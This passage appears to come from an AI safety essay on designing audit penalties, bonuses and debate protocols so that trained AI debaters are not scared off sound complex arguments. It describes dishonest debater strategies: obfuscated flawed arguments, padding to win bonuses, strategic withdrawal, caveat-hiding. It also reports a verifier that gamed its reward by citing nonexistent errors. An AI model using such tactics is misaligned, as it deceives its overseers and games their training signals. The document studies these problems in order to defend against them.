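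Medicine offers a little more direct evidence of what people give up. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems. Many also ordered tests they considered unnecessary, which is overcompliance rather than chilling. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour while insurance costs were rising, and they had an interest in showing that lawsuits did harm. The survey also couldn't show how many of the patients they avoided went without care.

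### How far lawyers resemble debaters

Lawyers, newspapers and doctors mostly respond to penalties imposed on other people. At the rate in the 1991 survey, a lawyer would work on a sanctioned case about once in 13 years, so most of the caution lawyers reported must have come from warnings and other people's cases. A debater in training learns from its own penalties over very many debates. All copies of the model share weights, so a penalty in one debate affects how it argues in all the others. A debater's behaviour should therefore follow the average penalty more closely than a lawyer's does, if audits are frequent enough for it to learn that average.

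Lawyers also had little idea of the error rate. In Kritzer and Zemans's results, the share of lawyers who had declined cases ranged from 10% to 29% across 11 districts. That share had almost no correlation (about 0.1) with the share who had worked on a sanctioned case. Eleven districts are too few to prove much, but the lawyers don't seem to have adjusted their caution to the local risk. Debaters who have learned the audit rate and the auditors' habits should adjust theirs, and would then mainly avoid the arguments that auditors tend to flag.

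The stakes in court and in AI debate differ even more. In the five districts, judges imposed sanctions in 205 rulings across the 55,328 cases, or about once in every 270 cases. The average payment did not much exceed $6,000 in any district, so the expected payment was less than $25 per case. The risk in a weak or novel case was surely much higher, and some of the cases were still in progress, but it is hard to believe that such sums alone made three lawyers in ten change how they handled a case. They probably also worried about their reputations and the time it would take to defend themselves. Neither concern applies to an AI debater, but proposals for rare audits expose it to penalties a hundred or more times larger than its gain from winning. The experience of courts is therefore good evidence that mistaken penalties can drive out honest arguments, but trainers can't use it to predict the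 penalty at which this will start to happen.

Trainers can find that out by running the same cases again without the penalty, which courts cannot do. Suppose they train two copies of a debater on the same 1,000 questions, one with no penalty and one with a penalty of 100. If the number of sound complex arguments falls from 400 without the penalty to 250 with it, and the number of flawed ones falls from 200 to 40, the penalty has deterred 150 sound arguments and 160 flawed ones. A third copy with a penalty of 200 would show whether the next increase deters more sound arguments than flawed ones, which is the test for overdeterrence.

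The trainers would need several runs at each penalty, because results vary by chance. They would also need questions with known answers and experts who could check the arguments in full. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check. On those, the trainers could still count the complex arguments the debater had stopped making, but they couldn't tell how many were sound.

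## Ways to protect sound complex arguments

If such an experiment showed that a penalty was driving out too many sound arguments, trainers could lower it, but sometimes no penalty works. In the running example (q = 0.02, D = 1, H = 0.3, β = 0.6), if auditors flag 25% of sound arguments, the penalty floor is 83 and the ceiling is only 60.

A workable penalty exists only if β/α is at least D/H. Here β/α is 2.4 and D/H is 3.3, so no penalty works. More reliable flags would raise β/α. Rewarding arguments that pass an audit would lower D/H, as would debate rules that make flawed arguments less likely to win.

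### Auditing the flags

A second auditor could check each flag before anyone imposes a penalty. Suppose it upholds 80% of the flags on flawed arguments but only 25% of the flags on sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first auditor's. The detection rate falls from 60% to 48%, but the false-flag rate falls much further, from 25% to 6.25%. Any penalty from 104 to 240 now deters the flawed argument without deterring the sound one.

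But a fifth of the flawed arguments that the first auditor flags then escape the penalty, which raises the floor from 83 to 104. The extra work is modest because only flagged arguments need a second audit. If one complex argument in ten is flawed, that is about 29% of those checked. Trainers with more auditing capacity could run the two-stage audit twice on each selected argument and penalize the debater if either run ends in an upheld flag. If errors are independent, β would be 73% and α 12%, and the window would run from 69 to 124.

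A second check of this kind has already helped to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or critical gap. At first the verifier's reward depended mainly on how close its score came to an expert's, so it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while citing errors that didn't exist.

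To prevent this, the team trained a checker to rate whether the problems in the verifier's report were real and justified its score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. On proofs held out for validation, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. So the verifier gave better reasons for its flags, but these figures don't show that it flagged fewer sound proofs. The verifier was also trained to get high ratings from this same checker.

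Later the team used the checker much as trainers would use a second auditor. The verifier examined each new proof several times. When the verifier reported a problem, the checker reviewed the report several times, and the report counted only if most reviews confirmed it. A proof got a low score only if enough confirmed reports supported it, and a perfect score only if no reported problem survived review. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no error rates.

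They expected the procedure to work, partly because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. But the checker considers only the errors that the verifier reported. If the verifier calls a proof correct and misses an obvious mistake, the checker is still instructed to accept the report. The check can therefore remove flags but can't add any, so it never raises β.

The verifier and the checker also ended up as a single model that had learned both tasks. This is a problem for a second audit, which helps only if the two auditors make different mistakes. In the table below, the auditors share some mistakes, and the second auditor upholds every false flag that those shared mistakes cause. It still upholds 25% of the other false flags and 80% of the true ones.

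| False flags due to shared mistakes | α | Penalty floor | Penalty ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.25% | 104 | 240 |
| 20% | 10% | 104 | 150 |
| 50% | 15.6% | 104 | 96 |
| 100% | 25% | 104 | 60 |

The window closes once shared mistakes cause more than about 43% of the false flags, and the real share could easily be higher. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained rejected mostly the same valid proofs from run to run. If its average error rate over eight runs matched its rate on a single run, a second run would have upheld at least 89% of the false flags from the first. In the running example, α would then stay above 22%, and no penalty would work even if the second run upheld every true flag.

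Using a different model as the second auditor may not help much, given the finding that nine leading judge models are worth only about two independent votes. Giving the second auditor information the first lacked, such as the debater's answer to the flag, might help more.

### Letting the debater answer

Before any penalty applies, trainers could require an auditor to name the step it thinks is wrong and win a short debate about that step with the argument's author. Many false flags should fail this test. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness, often about details that are conventionally left out, and an author accused of leaving out a lemma can reply by proving it.

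Debate theory has a similar rule for opponents. In the simplest protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The work might be a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Many of its steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws, but the judge makes only one such decision.

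This works if the debater can write out its reasoning in steps that a person can judge. Often that version would be far too long, so the debater relies on answers that only an AI can give. One of those answers may be wrong without either debater knowing which, and then the opponent can't identify the error.

Auditors would have the same difficulty. GPT-5.5 flagged 73% of invalid proofs but gave the right reason for only 55%, so requiring the auditor to locate the flaw might cut β in the running example from 60% to about 45%. The window would still open if the short debates rejected at least 46% of the false flags. But the author of a flawed argument can also respond, and it has practice persuading weak judges. If it persuades the judge to dismiss a third of the correctly located flaws, β falls to 30%. The penalty floor is then 167, and the debates must reject at least 64% of the false flags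 for the window to open.

The rule also protects obfuscated arguments whose conclusions the auditor can prove false. An auditor can run the standard primality test on RSA-2048 and learn that the number is composite without knowing which step of a dishonest argument that it is prime is wrong. Trainers could make an exception for such cases by letting an auditor flag a conclusion if the auditor's own short disproof of it survives a debate.

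*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests another test, in which the opponent asks the debater to solve related problems whose answers the opponent already knows. For RSA-2048, the opponent might multiply two large primes, keep them secret, and ask which range contains a factor of the product. A debater that can't answer probably doesn't know where the factors of RSA-2048 are either. The test works only for some kinds of problem.

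### Charging for failed challenges

If challenges trigger audits, a fee for failed challenges can stop opponents from challenging every long argument. Suppose a successful challenge earns the opponent 1 point, and audits flag 25% of sound arguments (α = 0.25) and 60% of flawed ones. Challenging a sound argument then loses points on average if the fee is above 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, while challenging a flawed one gains points on average if the fee is below 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With a fee between these values, an opponent that can tell sound arguments from flawed ones will challenge only the flawed ones. The fee doesn't change α, but auditors would seldom see a sound argument.

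An opponent that isn't sure whether an argument is flawed will let some flawed arguments pass. With a fee of 0.5, it will challenge if it thinks the argument has at least a 24% chance of being flawed. With a fee of 1, the chance has to be at least 71%. This is less of a problem with obfuscated arguments, because the opponent often knows that the conclusion is false even though it can't find the flaw.

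A fee would also make quibbling less attractive to critics like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, but it would have to rise with the length of the argument. If the auditor wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps, 39% of challenges to sound 100-step arguments would succeed, so the fee would have to exceed 0.65.

### Withdrawal and stated doubt

Trainers could give debaters time to withdraw an argument without penalty after hearing the opponent's objections, as Rule 11 now does for lawyers. This would mainly help honest debaters that are unsure of their arguments. With the independent second audit and a penalty of 104, a debater needs to be about 81% confident in a complex argument for it to be worth making. If the objections help the debater spot half of its accidentally flawed arguments, and it can withdraw them for a score of 0, the threshold falls to 67%.

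The deadline for withdrawing an argument has to come before trainers choose which debates to audit. Otherwise a debater with a flawed argument will avoid every penalty by withdrawing whenever it learns of an audit, and will keep its gain in the 98% of debates that nobody audits. Even with an early deadline, a dishonest debater can wait to see whether the opponent comes close to finding the flaw, and withdraw if so. It then escapes the penalty that an audit might have brought, but the judge no longer relies on the argument.

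A debater could instead mark the steps it doubts with caveats and receive a smaller penalty, or none, for flaws in those steps. Trainers would then miss flaws that a dishonest debater had hidden behind caveats, and such a debater might add a caveat to every step. The rule is safe only if judges give marked steps less weight, so that caveats reduce D as well as the penalty.

Shao and colleagues went further and rewarded a model for admitting its mistakes. Their proof-writing model also graded its own proofs. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. If the verifier and the checker make no mistakes, the rewards are as follows:

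| Verifier's score for the proof | Model assesses it accurately | Model calls it complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (complete) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal error) | 0.24 | 0 |

When the team simply asked a model to write a proof and assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. After training with these rewards, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs for competition problems it couldn't fully solve.

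But how well a reward for admitting mistakes works depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier wrongly scores a sound proof 0, the model earns nothing by defending the proof but can earn 0.24 by confessing to a nonexistent flaw, provided that the checker makes the same mistake. A debater under similar rules could learn to disown sound arguments of the kind that auditors misjudge.

### Paying for arguments that pass

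None of these rules compensates an honest debater for the risk it takes, but a subsidy would. According to Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Ivan Png's 1986 paper on judicial error showed that when courts make both kinds of mistake, the law needs a subsidy as well as a penalty to make people choose the best action. In debate, the subsidy could be a bonus R for every complex argument that passes an audit.

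Audits then change the average reward for a sound argument by

q[(1 − α)R − αS].

This is zero if

R = αS/(1 − α),

so a bonus of that size exactly compensates honest debaters for false flags. A flawed argument also earns the bonus when an auditor misses the flaw, but that happens less often. With the same bonus, its average loss from audits is

q[βS − (1 − β)R] = qS(β − α)/(1 − α).

This is positive whenever β is greater than α. A large enough penalty will therefore deter flawed arguments even if the auditor is only slightly better than chance. The smallest one that works is

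S = D(1 − α)/(q(β − α)).

In the running example, that means a penalty of about 107 and a bonus of about 36. The bonus in effect raises H from 0.3 to 0.84 but D only from 1 to 1.29, so D/H falls from 3.3 to 1.5, well below the β/α of 2.4. A bonus of 10 would be just enough to open the window, at a penalty of 90, but the sound argument would then be worth no more than the simple alternative.

A bonus can't replace the penalty altogether. With a bonus of 100 and no penalty, the sound and flawed arguments would both be worth 1.8. A debater with no sound argument would gain even more from a flawed one than before, because audits could only add to its reward.

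Honest debaters that are unsure of their arguments still run a risk, because the bonus compensates only for false flags. At a penalty of 107, a debater has to be at least 70% confident that its argument is sound. If trainers double both the penalty and the bonus, the threshold rises to 85%. The bonus therefore removes the penalty ceiling only for debaters that are certain.

Trainers also need to know the false-flag rate, α. With a penalty of 107 and a bonus of 36, the sound argument remains worth making as long as the true rate is below about 35%. With a penalty of 300 and a bonus of 100, that limit falls to about 29%. Risk aversion is also a problem, because the bonus compensates for the average loss, while a risk-averse debater gives more weight to the rare large penalty.

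The most serious objection is that α varies with argument length. The next table uses the auditor who wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps and catches a flawed one 60% of the time. The third column gives the average effect of audits on a sound argument if trainers use a bonus of 36 and a penalty of 107 at every length. The last column gives the bonus that would make this effect zero if the penalty were 84.

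| Steps | α | Effect of a fixed bonus and penalty | Bonus needed at a penalty of 84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9% | +0.57 | 4 |
| 30 | 14% | +0.32 | 14 |
| 100 | 39% | −0.41 | 54 |
| 300 | 78% | −1.51 | 293 |

The fixed bonus is larger than 10-step arguments need, but too small to keep debaters making sound 100-step arguments, which gain 0.3 and lose 0.41. A debater who gets too large a bonus will also make arguments more complex than necessary. It could give a 10-step argument for something obvious and still benefit, even if the judge would have rated a plain answer half a point higher.

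Chakraborty and McAfee explain why no fixed pair of payments can solve this. They study an authority that sees only imperfect evidence of people's conduct and wants one payment schedule that gives everyone the right incentives, whatever each person stands to gain. They prove that, for people who care only about averages, such a schedule exists (at least approximately) if and only if the evidence can distinguish any two mixtures of conduct that ought to cost different amounts on average.

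Flags alone fail this test. The auditor in the table flags 39% of sound 100-step arguments, and it also flags 39% of a group of 10-step arguments if 61% of that group is flawed. Trainers want to penalize the 10-step group and not the sound 100-step arguments, but payments that depend only on flags will treat the two groups alike.

Trainers can also see how long an argument is, so they could set a separate bonus for each length, as in the last column of the table. On average, a sound argument of any length then breaks even on audits, and a flawed argument loses qS(d − ε)/(1 − ε), where ε is the auditor's error rate per sound step and d is its chance of catching a flawed step. That loss doesn't depend on length, so a single penalty of 84 deters flawed arguments of any length.

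A bonus that rises with length invites padding. Suppose a debater takes a sound 10-step argument and adds 90 trivial steps that no auditor would object to. The argument's false-flag rate stays at 4.9%, but it qualifies for a bonus of 54 instead of 4. The padding adds about 0.95 points on average, more than three times the 0.3 that the argument itself gains. To prevent this, trainers would have to base the bonus on how likely an auditor is to misjudge the particular steps, which is much harder to measure than length.

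### Rules on the structure of arguments

Newer debate protocols are designed to make obfuscated arguments lose during the debate itself, which lowers D. In the running example, lowering D from 1 to 0.72 would open the window without changing the auditors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the opponent an easier job than ordinary recursive debate, in which the opponent has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. She scores if Bob's estimates for the new sub-claims show that she was right about the direction of his error, and she scores more for a larger error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

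Suppose Alice hides one false claim among 1,024 by splitting her argument into four sub-claims, then splitting each of those into four, and so on for five rounds. Neither debater can tell where the false claim is. Bob gives each of the first four sub-claims a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by 25 percentage points. The error falls to about six points in the next round and about a tenth of a point by the fifth. Alice scores only by finding errors in Bob's estimates, so her obfuscation gains her very little.

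If Alice is honest and knows the answer to every sub-claim, she can show where Bob is wrong. The stakes rise each round, so she eventually gains more than a dishonest Bob won earlier.

But Bob can also use low estimates against a sound argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all 20 of her sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects her conclusion with certainty, although his estimate for each sub-claim is only five percentage points too low.

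To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be "stable". If each sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number such as 4. In the example with 20 sub-claims, ρ is 20. An honest Alice needs only one stable way to make her case. If she is defending a large software change, for instance, she can supply enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. If she has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so the restriction makes debate less useful without making it less safe.

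The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires training to let Bob adapt to Alice's strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest doing this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their bound on the computing power Bob needs includes a factor that grows from 512 when Alice makes three sub-claims per round to about a billion when she makes ten. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error. Three researchers who later joined the project found it and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

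Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol. In their example, an AI has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and the assumption counts as justified if most correct published papers support it. Alice says two-thirds of the papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be incorrect or unsupportive. Bob can therefore pick one at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, without knowing which papers are bad.

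Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper would overturn her majority, but Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it. Under the new protocol, he can instead show that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once. The protocol measures sensitivity with the same ρ as prover-estimator debate. ρ is 4 when Alice cites two-thirds of the papers, 50 when she cites 50 of 99, and n for a conclusion that needs all of its n sub-claims.

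Alice must defend the paper Bob picks by splitting her claim about it into further sub-claims. This process repeats for d rounds, until a person judges the last sub-claim. If ρ is at most 4 in every round, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4^d. With three rounds, that is one debate in 64, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each split produced 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging nearly a million final claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the other does. This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate.

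A person judges only one final claim per debate, however long the argument is, so mistakes don't accumulate over its steps. This is part of the method's appeal for trainers worried about false flags. The theory assumes that this judgment is always right, but even a small error rate matters because Bob catches false answers so rarely. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 0.5% of true final claims and always rejects false ones. With three rounds, an honest Alice loses 0.5% of debates and a dishonest one may lose only 2.1%. That ratio of 4.1 is high enough to leave room for a penalty in the running example. With a fourth round, the ratio could be as low as 1.8, which is not high enough. Repeating the debate many times would make the difference in loss rates easier to see, but only if the judge's mistakes varied from one debate to the next.

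Both protocols exclude sound arguments that depend on every step. Most mathematical proofs are like this, and so is the 60-step argument that a program always asks before deleting a file, because a single unsafe deletion would make its conclusion false. Alice could keep each split within the limit by always dividing her argument in two, since a claim that needs two sub-claims has a sensitivity of only 2. But a 1,024-step proof would then take ten rounds, and Bob would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a single false step, so finding it would take about as much work as checking every step.

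Li and colleagues prove that any method that treats human judgment as a black box, consulted one question at a time, needs on the order of ρ^d judgments to check an argument this sensitive at every split.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write their proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and leave the less precise claims to debate. The computer would check the steps without error, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. A computer could also check the file-deletion argument if the program were simple enough to verify formally. Many arguments in law or medicine depend on every step and have no formal version, so trainers who want debaters to make them will still have to rely on audits.
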